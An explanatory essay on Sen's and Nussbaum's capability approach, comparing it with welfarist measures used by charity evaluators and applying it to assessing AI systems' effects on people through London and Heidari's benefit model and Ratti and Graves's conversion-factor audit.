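# The capability approach as a measure of wellbeing and a goal for AI

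## What do Sen and Nussbaum mean by capabilities?

The capability approach is a framework for judging how well people live by what they are really free to do and to be, rather than by their income, happiness or satisfied preferences. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen began it in 1979, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a partial theory of justice on it. Development economists use it to study poverty, and Sen helped shape the United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Reports around it. More recently, philosophers and computer scientists have brought it into debates about artificial intelligence (AI), both as a standard for judging how AI systems affect people and as a goal those systems might pursue. Both uses depend on the meaning of "capability", which Sen and Nussbaum define more precisely than everyday speech does.

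### Equality of what?

Most theories of justice call for equality in something, but they disagree about what. In *Equality of What?*, a lecture at Stanford University, Sen (1979) examined three answers. Utilitarians want the largest possible sum of utility, meaning happiness or satisfied desire, so they would give each extra unit of income to whoever gains most from it. Others would give everyone the same total utility. The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), compared people by their "primary goods", which he presumed any rational person would want: rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. He allowed inequalities in these goods only where the worst-off benefit.

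Sen tested all three theories on the case of a disabled man who gets half as much utility from any given income as his neighbour does. A utilitarian dividing a fixed sum between the two would give the disabled man less, because his neighbour turns money into happiness more efficiently. Rawls would give him neither more nor less on account of his disability. Someone who equalises total utility would give him more, but only while he is unhappy. If a cheerful temperament, modest hopes or the expectation of a reward in the afterlife raises his utility to match everyone else's, the argument for helping him disappears, although he still cannot get about. Sen concluded that all three theories lack a notion of "basic capabilities", of "a person being able to do certain basic things": to move around, to meet one's nutritional needs, to have clothes and shelter, to take part in the life of the community.

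Rawls defended leaving out hard cases such as disability by arguing that they can distract our moral perception, because they turn our thoughts to distant people whose fate arouses pity. Sen replied that hard cases exist, and that a theorist who leaves them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. The problem also extends beyond disability, because people's needs vary with their health, the climate, their working conditions and their body size, so equal bundles of goods leave them with unequal lives. Sen called Rawls's focus on the goods themselves a kind of "fetishism", since what matters about a good is what it does for the person who has it. He granted that an index of primary goods might serve quite well if people were all much alike.

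Robeyns's *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* (2017), a review of the capability literature, cites work by Caterina Ruggeri Laderchi on a Chilean household survey. Income by itself did not significantly predict shortfalls in health, schooling and child nutrition, and its role depended heavily on other features of the person, the household and the region. This is good evidence against using income to measure how people are doing. It is less direct evidence about freedom, because the survey recorded what people had achieved and not what they could have chosen.

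### Functionings, capabilities and conversion factors

The distinction between functionings and capabilities is central to the approach. A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished, reading or taking part in politics. A capability is a person's real freedom to achieve a functioning, which requires more than formal permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes a citizen who has every legal right to vote but lacks the capability, because she lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no transport.

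Capabilities also have to be considered together, because a family may have enough money for rent or for school fees but not for both. A person's capability set is therefore all the combinations of functionings they could achieve, from which they choose one life. The set depends partly on other people's choices. In Robeyns's example, a teenager whose parents can afford higher education for only one child is free to go only if no older sibling has already gone.

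The standard illustration is hunger. Someone who fasts and someone who starves have the same nutritional functioning, since neither is well nourished, but the person who fasts could eat. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, gives the example of Mahatma Gandhi, who fasted to protest British rule in India and whose body fared no better than a famine victim's. A measure that records only what people achieve does not distinguish fasting from starving.

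Conversion factors are the conditions that determine how far someone can turn a resource or a formal right into a functioning. Robeyns sorts them into three groups and illustrates them with a bicycle, which provides mobility. Personal factors are characteristics of the rider. Someone who never learned to cycle, or whose legs are too weak, gets little mobility from a bicycle. Social factors include norms and power relations, such as a custom that forbids women to ride. Environmental factors cover climate, terrain and infrastructure. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, contrast a bicycle in the Netherlands, which has cycling infrastructure, with one in a desert, where it is almost useless. Many of these conditions can be changed, and a government may improve mobility more by building a road or running cycling lessons than by handing out bicycles.

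Sen counted a person's position relative to others as a separate source of variation in what people can do with the same income. He drew on Adam Smith's remark about the clothes one needs "to appear in public without shame". Those clothes cost more in a richer society, so a person there needs a higher income to achieve the same functioning.

### Sen's formula

Sen put these ideas into symbols in his book *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). Let x be the resources a person has, and let f be one way of using them. The result is

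b = f(x)

where b is a list of functionings, a snapshot of what the person does and is. Usually someone can use the same things in several ways. Call the collection of feasible ways F, and call the collection of resource bundles within the person's reach X. The capability set Q is then every b that some feasible choice would produce:

Q = { f(x) : f in F, x in X }

F includes the conversion factors. In Sen's full version, goods first yield characteristics (rice yields nutrition, a bicycle yields transport), and people then turn these into functionings. The characteristics are the same whoever owns the goods, so only F reflects differences between people.

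Saith (2001), in *Capabilities*, works through a case that needs only a sack of rice and a bicycle. Call the owner Anna. If she rides, she burns energy and ends up moderately nourished and mobile. If she leaves the bicycle at home, she ends up well nourished and stationary. Her capability set has two members:

Q(Anna) = { (moderately nourished, mobile), (well nourished, stationary) }

Now add a second person, Bela, with the same rice and the same bicycle, who lives where there is no passable road. Riding is not among the feasible uses, so

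Q(Bela) = { (well nourished, stationary) }

The two people have the same resources but different freedom. If Anna stays at home, they also have the same functionings, and only a comparison of their capability sets shows that she is better placed. A bodily difference would have the same effect as a missing road. In Saith's example, a person with a parasitic infection eats as much rice as someone without one but is poorly nourished.

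The formula does not set the value of a functioning or of a set of options. In a passage that *Sen on well being* (2011) reproduces, Sen describes wellbeing first as a list of functionings, which becomes a single number only through a "valuation function" that weighs each item against the others, and someone has to choose those weights. Valuing a whole set is harder still. Economists have traditionally valued a set of options by the best use a person can make of it, and on that rule Anna has no advantage over Bela if she prefers staying at home. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, rejects the rule because she holds that options are freedoms and that freedom has value in itself. Ranking sets on that basis is a separate technical problem, and so is observing them, because the options people turn down leave little trace. Nussbaum admits that researchers usually have to infer a capability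 from seeing people exercise it.

### Nussbaum's ten central capabilities

Sen mostly wanted to compare lives. Nussbaum wants to say what a government owes its citizens, and for that purpose she gives the comparison a definite content. Her ten central capabilities are:

1. Life: living to the end of a human life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: enjoying good health, including reproductive health, with enough food and adequate shelter.
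3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safe from assault, with choice in sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: thinking and creating with the help of an education, and expressing oneself freely.
5. Emotions: loving, grieving and feeling justified anger, without overwhelming fear.
6. Practical reason: forming a view of what is good and planning one's own life by it.
7. Affiliation: living with and caring about others, with the standing of an equal.
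8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and the natural world.
9. Play: laughing, playing and enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, and holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others.

Nussbaum chooses the capabilities on her list by asking what a life worthy of human dignity requires. She concedes that dignity is a vague idea and uses it only alongside others, such as respect and equal citizenship, but she argues that it leads to different decisions in real cases. For example, a child with a severe cognitive disability might be content without schooling. A policy-maker concerned with satisfaction could leave the child unschooled, but one concerned with dignity would have to develop the child's mental abilities.

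Nussbaum holds that each of the ten capabilities has a threshold, and that a society that leaves anyone below one is to that extent unjust. A surplus in one capability cannot make up for a shortfall in another, so feeding citizens well does not excuse denying them religious freedom. Each nation sets the precise levels through its constitution, courts and legislature, and Nussbaum advises nations to aim high without being utopian. Some capabilities, such as voting, must be equal for everyone, because giving women half a vote would be an insult however high the minimum was set. For others, such as housing, a decent minimum for everyone may be enough even if some houses are better than others. When two thresholds conflict, she does not try to calculate how much of one capability to give up for the other. For example, poor parents in India may need their children's wages to survive, which keeps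 the children out of school. The state of Kerala responded with flexible school hours and a midday meal worth more than the lost wages.

Nussbaum also distinguishes three kinds of capability. Basic capabilities are the innate faculties that make later development possible. (In 1979 Sen had used the same term for the elementary freedoms that the disabled man lacked.) Internal capabilities are the traits and skills that people develop from these faculties through training, such as confidence or skill in public argument. Combined capabilities are internal capabilities together with the political, social and economic conditions in which a person can use them, and they correspond to what Sen calls capabilities. A country that educates its people to discuss politics and then censors them has produced the internal capability without the combined one. Nussbaum holds that governments should aim at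 combined capabilities and give more help to those who need more to reach the threshold.

Nussbaum takes a further condition, security, from the political theorists Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit. Her running example is Vasanti, a woman in Gujarat who had left an abusive husband and was living on a loan from her brothers. The loan gave Vasanti real options, but her brothers could demand repayment at any time. When a women's association lent her the money instead, she could count on those options as long as she kept up her payments.

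### The dispute over the list

Sen has never drawn up such a list. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) argues that it would be a mistake to build a "mausoleum" for one final list that serves every purpose. A study of famine and a study of disability need different items and different weights. In 2005, he added that he accepts lists as such and has named many important capabilities himself, but objects to theorists fixing one list for all societies and all time, because the choice belongs to public discussion.

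Nussbaum's objection to Sen is that "freedom" covers far too much. Ratti and Graves give the example of someone who is able to become a hitman, with clients to hire him and no police to stop him. He has a capability in the technical sense, but nobody would want a government to protect it. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, gives more ordinary examples. Firms' freedom to pollute limits other people's freedom to breathe clean air, and rich people's freedom to make large campaign donations weakens the votes of the poor. The freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet matters little to justice. She argues that if a society promises its citizens "freedom" without saying which freedoms, the promise is too vague for anyone to tell whether it has been kept.

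At a public discussion in Bielefeld in 2001, Sen answered that freedom is always good in itself, though people can use it badly, just as male strength is good though some men use it to beat women. Nussbaum, who reports this reply, finds it unsatisfying because some freedoms are unjust by definition, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race. She thinks it absurd to call that freedom good in itself and bad only in use. Her position seems stronger. Sen can still say that citizens will reject such freedoms once they discuss them, but many societies have discussed justice at length and left women as second-class citizens, and Nussbaum holds that some matters are too important to leave to whim or custom. Public discussion is also not a neutral starting point. Jansson (2015), in *Sen’s Perfectionist ‘Reason To Value’*, objects that Sen treats deliberation as valuable before anyone has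 deliberated about it.

Nussbaum's list invites the charge of paternalism, since a philosopher appears to be telling everyone how to live. She answers that it names capabilities, not functionings. The Amish, who think it wrong to take part in politics, can support everyone's right to vote without ever using it. She also keeps the list short, abstract and open to revision, and offers it to other countries as a basis for persuasion, not as grounds for intervention. This answers the charge as far as adults' own choices go, but it doesn't address Sen's complaint about who writes the list. Robeyns (2016), in *Capabilitarianism*, thinks a capability theory may even accept some paternalism, because adults often choose badly by their own standards.

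Neither Sen nor Nussbaum argues for maximising capability. Nussbaum asks for a minimum level and leaves open how to treat inequalities above it. In his 1979 lecture, Sen noted that one could equalise an index of basic capabilities, give priority to whoever has least, or add up the gains, and he called equality of basic capabilities only a "partial guide" to what morality requires. He later gave an example of why he wanted other principles too. Given the same care, women tend to live longer than men, so someone who cared only about an equal capability to live long could argue for giving men more medical attention. Sen rejects that conclusion because it is unfair to give women less care than men for the same illness, and comparing capabilities does not reveal that unfairness.

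## Should altruists measure freedom or welfare?

A donor with a fixed budget has to compare lives, and most organisations that advise donors do this by welfare, health or income. Many of these organisations belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Much of the movement's thinking is close to welfarism, the view that how good a situation is depends only on the welfare of the individuals in it, usually understood as happiness or satisfied preferences. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, calls utilitarianism a special case of welfarism. A welfarist could give priority to the worst-off instead of maximising total welfare, so long as nothing except welfare counts.

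### How charity evaluators compare outcomes

Health economists count health-adjusted life years. They give each condition a weight between 0 for full health and 1 for death, and multiply it by how long the condition lasts. Ten years with a condition of weight 0.2 count as a loss of two healthy years. The unit works well for comparing a vaccine with an operation, but it doesn't measure schooling or income.

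A wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person, for one year, so it covers anything that changes how people rate their lives. In *Estimating moral weights* (2020), the Happier Lives Institute, a charity research group, used WELLBYs to put a value on both doubling one person's consumption for a year and preventing the death of a child under five.

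The charity evaluator GiveWell (2025) uses a mixture. It gives a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for a year and expresses other outcomes as multiples of that.

| Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for one year | 1 |
| Preventing the loss of one healthy year to disability | 2.3 |
| Preventing a lifetime of disability from clubfoot | 30 |
| Preventing the death of a newborn | 84 |
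| Preventing the death of a forty-year-old | 86 |
| Preventing the death of a five-year-old | 134 |

These numbers come from several sources. In early 2019 GiveWell used its own staff's values, which put a child's life at 48 and an adult's at 85. It then paid for a survey of about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya, who valued survival more highly than the staff had, especially the survival of young children. GiveWell moved both figures to 100 and later adjusted them by age using a survey of about 70 large donors. It describes the result as ad hoc and unsatisfactory. The weights leave out autonomy and people's own sense of how their lives are going. They also matter for funding decisions, since doubling the value of consumption might lift some income programmes above GiveWell's funding threshold. GiveWell says in *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* that it is considering moral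 frameworks that give more importance to economic empowerment.

### A worked comparison

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two programmes cost $100,000 each. One treats 1,000 people for depression, and each of them rates their life 0.8 points higher for a year. The other offers legal aid and safe housing to any of the 10,000 married women in a district who wants to leave her husband. Only 200 women accept, and their life satisfaction rises by 1 point for a year. The other 9,800 rate their lives the same as before.

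Therapy: 1,000 × 0.8 = 800 WELLBYs

Safe exit: (200 × 1) + (9,800 × 0) = 200 WELLBYs

Therapy scores four times as high as the exit programme on the satisfaction survey. A capability theorist would instead look at what each person can now do. The exit programme gives all 10,000 women a safe way to leave their marriages, when before they could only stay. Therapy also enlarges people's freedom, since depression can keep them from working or seeing friends, but it does so for a tenth as many. The exit programme therefore wins unless relief from depression is worth more than ten times as much per person as a safe way out of a marriage. Somebody has to judge whether it is, since the satisfaction survey doesn't settle that question.

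The estimate of zero benefit for the 9,800 women who stay may also be wrong. Sen argues that how a household divides its food, work and money depends partly on how each member would fare if cooperation broke down, so a wife who could leave may get a better deal without leaving. He cites Zarina Bhatty's 1980 study of women in Allahabad who made beedis, a type of crude cigarette. Most of those who earned money had more say in how the family spent it. If the exit programme raised the satisfaction of each woman who stayed by 0.07 points, it would produce 886 WELLBYs in total and beat therapy on the welfarist's measure. A survey of ordinary size would probably not detect an effect that small.

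### Do satisfaction scores hide deprivation?

The best-known objection to such surveys concerns adaptive preferences, which are desires or levels of satisfaction that people have lowered to fit a deprived situation. It has three steps:

1. Deprived people lower their expectations to match what seems possible.
2. Their satisfaction scores therefore understate what they have lost.
3. An altruist who directs aid by those scores will therefore misdirect it.

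Sen thinks that people who see no prospect of change have good reason, from their own point of view, to lower their expectations. They can spare themselves disappointment by wanting less and taking "pleasure in small mercies". He also thinks this helps inequality last, because "the underdog comes to accept the legitimacy of the unequal order".

Sen's most famous evidence comes from Singur, a village in West Bengal. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) identifies the source as a 1944 survey by the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health. Widows there were less likely than widowers to describe their health as poor, and Sen took this as a sign that women had learned not to complain. This is thin evidence for such a broad claim, because the survey covered one village in the year after the Bengal famine, and self-reports alone can't show whether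 the widows overlooked their illnesses or had fewer of them.

Sen later made a broader comparison between Indian states. Kerala has the country's highest literacy and longevity, but also by far its highest rate of reported illness. People in Bihar have short lives and poor medical services but report very little illness. Sen concluded that people with schooling and access to doctors are better at recognising their own illnesses.

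If that were the full explanation, poorer and less educated people should also report less illness. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) found the opposite in large national surveys, in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?* People with no formal education had about one and a half times the odds of reporting illness as people with more schooling. Srinivasan and colleagues found the same pattern in a 2014 survey. They also describe a 2002 study of Kerala by Dilip that supports Sen. In that study, people in the highest spending group were 41% more likely to report an illness than those in the lowest. Dilip suspected that easier access to health care partly explained such differences.

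These results rule out adaptation strong enough to hide the whole gap between rich and poor, but they allow a weaker kind. If 30% of poor people and 15% of rich people were ill, but the poor noticed only two-thirds of their illnesses, surveys would show 20% against 15%. The poor would still appear sicker, but the gap would be a third of its true size. Real data look somewhat like this. The economist Adam Wagstaff noted in 2002 that income-related gaps in malnutrition and mortality tend to be wider than gaps in how people rate their health.

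Health reports don't directly measure life satisfaction. *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2016) followed about 54,000 people in Germany and found that their satisfaction fell when they became poor and showed little sign of recovering while they stayed poor. This is evidence against the idea that people get used to anything. But people who become poor can remember being better off, and Sen is mostly worried about people who have been deprived all their lives.

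Welfarists and capability theorists disagree about whether people who have lowered their expectations understate their losses. If a woman has come to feel content with little, a welfarist may say that she has lost less and that her score is correct. Sen answers that hunger and untreated illness are bad for her however she feels about them. More data won't settle this, because they disagree about what a loss is. But if the woman feels miserable and has only learned to report a 7, welfarists have a problem too, because her score is then a poor measure even of her satisfaction.

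WELLBYs count the change that a programme causes, so a rise in life satisfaction from 7 to 8 is worth as much as a rise from 2 to 3. Using them therefore doesn't automatically direct aid away from contented poor people. These people lose out only if their scores rise too little when their lives improve. This could well happen, because people get used to good things as well as bad ones. Suppose a girl learns to read, and her satisfaction rises by 1 point in the first year, by half a point in the second and not at all after that. The programme counts for 1.5 WELLBYs, although she will use the skill for the rest of her life.

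All in all, the argument gives a good reason not to rely on satisfaction scores alone. It does not show that they are worthless.

### Options that people do not take

Ryan Briggs, an academic who has defended the capability approach to effective altruists, offers an argument that does not depend on anyone having adapted to their circumstances. In his example, two girls both want to become doctors, and do. One has domineering parents who would have allowed nothing else, though she doesn't mind. The other's parents would have supported whatever she chose. Both girls got what they wanted, so most preference-satisfaction theories treat them as equally well off. Briggs thinks the second girl was much better off. He likewise argues that a city where women can walk safely at night is better than one where they can't, even if no woman in the safe city wants to go for a walk.

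A welfarist can reasonably reply that children change their minds, and the girl with supportive parents was insured against that, so her expected satisfaction was higher even though she never needed the insurance. To test whether the option is valuable in itself, we have to imagine a girl who was certain never to want anything else, and many people's intuitions are weaker in that case. The examples show that an evaluator should count unused options, but they leave open whether those options are good in themselves or only as insurance.

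Some poor people seem to place a high value on having an option. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes pilot surveys from 2025 that asked people in Kenya and India to choose between cash transfers and other benefits. Nearly everyone said that no amount of cash would make them give up a programme that offered family planning to a young woman who was not yet pregnant. These answers shouldn't be read as placing infinite weight on reproductive freedom, because only about a quarter of the Kenyan sample refused all cash offers when the alternative was saving a child's life, and hardly anyone thinks access to contraception matters more than that. IDinsight used a different question format for family planning and suspects that many people were rejecting the trade-off itself.

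Briggs also defends GiveWell's focus on survival and income. Nobody knows exactly which lives people will want to lead, but almost all of them require being alive and having some resources, so an evaluator who wants to give people more options can start with those two. This seems right as a defence of what GiveWell measures, but it doesn't explain how GiveWell came to measure it, and Briggs says he doesn't know whether its staff read Sen. The argument also cannot justify a ratio of 134 to 1. A capability theorist would also want to adjust income for conversion factors such as disability and remoteness.

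### What welfarists say in reply

A staff member of the Happier Lives Institute, writing in a personal capacity, answered Briggs with several objections. The most practical is that trade-offs need a common unit. People care about many things, such as children, art, religion and freedom, and an altruist who can't fund everything has to weigh them against each other. Briggs would rather track a few clearly important things separately and ask the people concerned what they need. He thinks being roughly right is better than being precise about the wrong thing. But a funder who pays for a clinic instead of a school has at least implicitly put a relative value on the two.

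The welfarist is right that there must be an exchange rate, but it doesn't have to come from life satisfaction. GiveWell, for example, builds a common unit from judgements about survival, health and consumption. Valuing a saved life in WELLBYs also requires judging which level of life satisfaction is no better than not existing. Fifty years at a satisfaction of 5 come to 250 WELLBYs if that level is 0, and to 150 if it is 2.

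The staff member next objects that the capability approach is itself paternalistic, because somebody has to choose which capabilities to promote. Briggs had picked the ones that seemed "clearly important" to him. He replied that people are free to ignore an option, whereas an altruist who tries to maximise happiness has already decided what other people's lives are for. He pointed out that many religious people say their own happiness is not their main goal. For similar reasons, he thinks an AI that maximised people's options would be safer than one that maximised their happiness. Each side is partly right, because offering an option leaves the recipient freer than pushing her towards a result, but the donor still decides which options to pay for.

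The staff member would make that decision with data on satisfaction, because people are bad at predicting what will satisfy them. They underestimate the importance of conditions that are hard to imagine beforehand and that they will never get used to. Long-running surveys can correct such mistakes. Briggs objects that these surveys show only which functionings raise a satisfaction score. He gives the example of American women, who in the 1970s were happier on average than men despite lacking many of men's freedoms. He doubts that this was a reason to concentrate on helping men, and he expects that few women today would choose to go back. The staff member replies that a poll asking them this would suffer from the same errors of prediction, and that if women's satisfaction has fallen, we should look for the cause. Looking for the cause is good advice, but a woman can prefer today's freedoms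 without predicting that they will make her more satisfied, so her preference need not rest on such an error.

The staff member accepts that this implies helping an unhappy billionaire before a happy farmer, but adds that in practice there are many unhappy farmers, and they cost much less to help.

A harder problem for Briggs is that his theory may reduce to the preference-satisfaction theory he rejects. He wants to weight each set of capabilities by how much people value it. If "value" just means "want", he is still satisfying preferences, only preferences about options. The problem of adaptation then returns too, since a woman who has learned not to want a political voice will give it a low weight. Briggs concedes that capability theorists will often recommend the same things as welfarists. He points to Sen's alternative, in which communities discuss and rank capabilities for themselves,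 but deprived people bring the same lowered expectations to those discussions.

A fixed list such as Nussbaum's avoids this, but somebody has to write it. Ozy Brennan, in *On Capabilitarianism*, thinks the list is still worthwhile because it "puts its arbitrariness up front", where critics can argue with it. Brennan argues that utilitarians make equally arbitrary choices about how to measure happiness but tend to keep quiet about them. Brennan also offers three tests for what belongs on the list. A central capability opens up many other options, as literacy does. It also tends to support other central capabilities. For example, political rights help to prevent famine because voters punish politicians who let them starve. Finally, it helps people to plan their own lives and form relationships.

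Brennan adds that a mistaken entry does limited harm, since nobody has to use a capability they think worthless. That is true for the individual but much less so for a charity, because money it spends on a worthless option could have funded a good one. The tests themselves are more useful because they give a donor reasons for a weighting that do not depend on how much deprived people have learned to want, although they do not produce numbers.

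### Two indices built on the approach

The best-known attempts to produce numbers are the Human Development Index and the Multidimensional Poverty Index. The United Nations Development Programme calculates the Human Development Index for whole countries from health, education and income. It places each on a scale from 0 to 1 between a fixed minimum and maximum:

- Health is life expectancy at birth, on a scale from 20 to 85 years.
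- Education is the average of two ratios: the years of schooling a child can expect, divided by 18, and the years that adults have completed, divided by 15.
- Income is national income per person, from $100 to $75,000, on a logarithmic scale, so that each extra dollar counts for less in a richer country.

The index is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. An invented country with a life expectancy of 65, 12 expected and 6 completed years of schooling, and an income of $5,000 per person would score 0.69 for life expectancy, 0.53 for schooling and 0.59 for income, which gives an index of 0.60. Briggs admits that equal weights for the three parts are hard to defend, but he points out that using income alone gives it a weight of 100%.

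The Multidimensional Poverty Index, published by the UN Development Programme and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative, uses household surveys to measure ten deprivations. Undernutrition, the death of a child, too few years of schooling and a child out of school count for one-sixth each. Poor cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing and a lack of basic assets count for one-eighteenth each. A household is poor if its deprivations add up to at least one-third. The index is the share of people who are poor multiplied by the average weighted share of deprivations they suffer. If 40% of people are poor and suffer half the weighted deprivations on average, the index is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

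Both indices mostly record functionings, along with some resources such as income and electricity. A child whom the school turned away counts the same as one whose parents kept her at home. The poverty index also gives everyone in a household the same status, which hides the inequality between husbands and wives that worried Sen. Functioning and capability differ little for survival and nutrition, because nearly everyone who can eat enough does. They differ much more for voting, worship or leaving a marriage, where many people decline an option they are glad to have. Neither index covers any of these three.

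## How can capabilities be used to judge what AI does to people?

The Human Development Index and the Multidimensional Poverty Index describe whole countries and households. Judging a particular AI system requires a method that assesses its effects on individuals, because the same system may give one person more options and another fewer. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, developed such a method by extending Sen's formula for the capability set. They note that about half of published AI ethics guidelines do not mention benefit to anyone, and that the rest usually describe it in general terms.

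### A formal model of benefit

In Sen's formula, b = f(x), a person uses resources x to achieve functionings b. London and Heidari write

b = f(x; s, c)

where c stands for the person's characteristics, such as eyesight or the skill of reading, and s for social conditions, such as roads, libraries and dress codes. An AI system that the person can buy counts as a resource, and so does information about how to use it. People can choose among their resources and ways of using them, but at the moment of choice they have to take c and s as given. The capability set Q is, as before, everything they could achieve by some such choice.

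London and Heidari then define "real freedom" as the part of the capability set that meets every basic threshold:

Q* = { b in Q : r(b) ≥ θ }

Here r(b) rates a life on each basic capability, for which they suggest Nussbaum's ten, and θ lists the minimum levels. A life that falls below even one minimum lies outside Q*. The minimums are the same in every society, but they can vary with a person's characteristics, since a severe disability may make some levels impossible to reach.

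Real freedom leaves out what the person cares about. A writer who wants a quiet room and a camper who wants the wilderness may have the same options and rank them differently. London and Heidari therefore add a function v, which rates each life on each of the person's own goals. Sen's valuation function produced a single number, but London and Heidari keep the ratings separate because many people deny that family and career can be measured on one scale. One life beats another only if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. A person's best available life plans are those that no other available life beats, and there may be several. The ratings reflect considered values, which they distinguish from passing preferences, such as a drunk person's wish to send a text message.

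An AI system, or anyone using one, interacts with a person by changing their resources, characteristics or social conditions. This includes people who never touch the system, such as a job applicant whom a screening program rejects. London and Heidari set two conditions that every permissible interaction must meet:

1. Real freedom must not become empty. At least one available life must still meet every threshold.
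2. The best life plans must not be worsened. For each of them, the person must still have an option that is at least as good on every goal.

The first condition is weak, since a system could take away 99 of a person's 100 options for an acceptable life and still satisfy it. London and Heidari accept this because people may reasonably give up some options for something better, and the second condition protects the options they value most. Even together, the conditions would not rule out the behavior of the domineering parents in Briggs's example of the two doctors, so long as their daughter still met the threshold for planning her own life. Adaptive preferences also weaken the second condition, because modest life plans are easy to protect. They do not weaken the first, because its thresholds do not depend on what anyone wants.

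### A smart speaker and a meal planner

London and Heidari illustrate the model with an older adult in the early stages of cognitive decline. Shopping has become difficult for her. She struggles to plan meals, buys the same things twice and overspends. Call her Clara, and suppose that she cares about living independently and about cooking for friends. With invented ratings out of 10 for these two goals, her best available plans are:

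- living alone on ready meals: (6, 2)
- living with her daughter, who helps her cook: (3, 5)

Suppose Clara gets a voice-controlled smart speaker, which lets her play music without finding her phone. She can do something new, so her capability set has grown, but her ratings on both of her goals are unchanged. London and Heidari call this a weak benefit. They think almost any product can offer someone a weak benefit, which makes it easy for sellers to exaggerate what a product will do for people.

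A meal-planning assistant suggests menus within her budget, keeps track of her ingredients and guides her through each recipe. It adds a third plan:

- living alone and cooking for friends: (7, 6)

This is better than both of the others, so the assistant gives Clara a meaningful benefit. A benefit is also meaningful if it improves someone's basic capabilities. If Clara had become malnourished, an assistant that brought her back above the threshold for bodily health would give her a meaningful benefit even if she hated cooking. The same speaker could meaningfully benefit someone whose life revolved around music.

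Meaningful help brings a risk, because once Clara relies on the assistant to stay independent, any fault in it threatens her independence. London and Heidari also warn against assuming that a new product is the best remedy, since a change in social conditions, such as better transport to the shops, might help her more.

### When help turns into control

Suppose Clara's son installs a device that monitors her at home and reports to him. He values her safety, but she cares more about her privacy. Although he means well, he is acting on his own idea of a good life for her, which London and Heidari call unjustified paternalism.

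They contrast it with a case from the philosopher Alan Goldman. A woman absorbed in conversation steps onto a train going the wrong way, and her friend pulls her off. The friend knows where she wants to go. The woman doesn't know she is on the wrong train, and there is no time to tell her. Being grabbed by the hand is a small burden compared with a journey in the wrong direction. Paternalism is justified only when all four conditions are met. Even then, stopping the whole train would have gone too far. Clara's son doesn't meet the conditions because he misjudged her values and could have asked her.

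Some AI systems could pass the test, such as a car that brakes when its driver is distracted, or software that people install on their own phones to disconnect scam calls. London and Heidari expect such cases to be rare, because anyone who intervenes is likely to be overconfident about what the other person values.

The same device can illustrate other wrongs. If the son threatens to withdraw his help unless Clara accepts it, he coerces her. If he hides how much it records, he deceives her, and since information is a resource, he also distorts her view of what she can do. If the manufacturer designs it to steer her into purchases that profit the company at her expense, the manufacturer exploits her. Domination, the broadest of these wrongs, occurs when someone has enough power over Clara's information or circumstances to get her to do what they want, whatever her own values are. The motive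 need not be money. For example, a person who controls what a social media platform displays might use that control to build support for a political movement.

The formulas fit some of these wrongs better than others. A person can be exploited through an unfair offer that she accepts freely and with full information. London and Heidari say this breaks their first condition, because unfair treatment puts her below Nussbaum's threshold for affiliation, which requires equal standing. But an extra offer that she could refuse leaves her other options in place, so it can't empty her real freedom. The wrong is in how the other party treats her, which can't be found by comparing her options before and after the offer.

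The conditions also apply to one person at a time. If hiring software chooses between two equally good candidates for a job, the one it rejects may lose her best life plan even though nobody has wronged her. London and Heidari leave the ranking of competing claims to later work on justice.

They also offer the model as a common dictionary for ethicists and engineers, and warn against turning it into software that checks compliance automatically, which they expect would raise serious ethical and technical problems. The warning seems wise, because such a program would need to know all of Clara's options and her considered values, and a company that collected all this would gain the kind of power over her that counts as a danger in the model.

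### Auditing a tool by its conversion factors

Developers need a procedure as well as a shared vocabulary, and Ratti and Graves propose one for companies auditing their own AI tools. The auditors ask which conversion factors people need to benefit from the tool, and how its data and design take account of those factors.

Ratti and Graves apply these questions to a widely used American algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues analysed in 2019. The algorithm used patients' healthcare spending to estimate how ill they were. Spending is a reasonable guide to illness among people who can get care, but someone without insurance or a nearby clinic may spend little however ill they are. The algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. It had seemed fair because it predicted spending equally well for both groups.

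Their longer example is an imaginary company that delivers meals to people with diabetes and uses an AI tool to select patients from their health records. The auditors would examine each stage of the work:

- Purpose: the developers may have assumed that everyone has a freezer and a microwave, which excludes people in insecure housing.
- Data: developers tend to prefer clean electronic records to scanned documents full of errors. The scanned ones may come from poorer areas, whose patients then drop out of the data.
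- Gaps: a missing test result may mean that the patient had no transport to the clinic, ignored medical advice or tested at home without reporting it.
- Results: if the company measures success by patients' own glucose tests, it assumes that they know how to do them.

The audit has four steps. First, the developers document how they built the tool. Software then searches the documents for passages that relate to conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists study those passages alongside research on what patients need. Finally, they meet the developers to discuss changes to the design.

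Ratti and Graves offer the capability approach as an alternative to lists of principles such as autonomy and justice, which companies and auditors can interpret differently. They admit that talk of capabilities could turn out to be just as vague. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) similarly admits that saying AI shapes people's capabilities adds little until someone examines the conversion factors.

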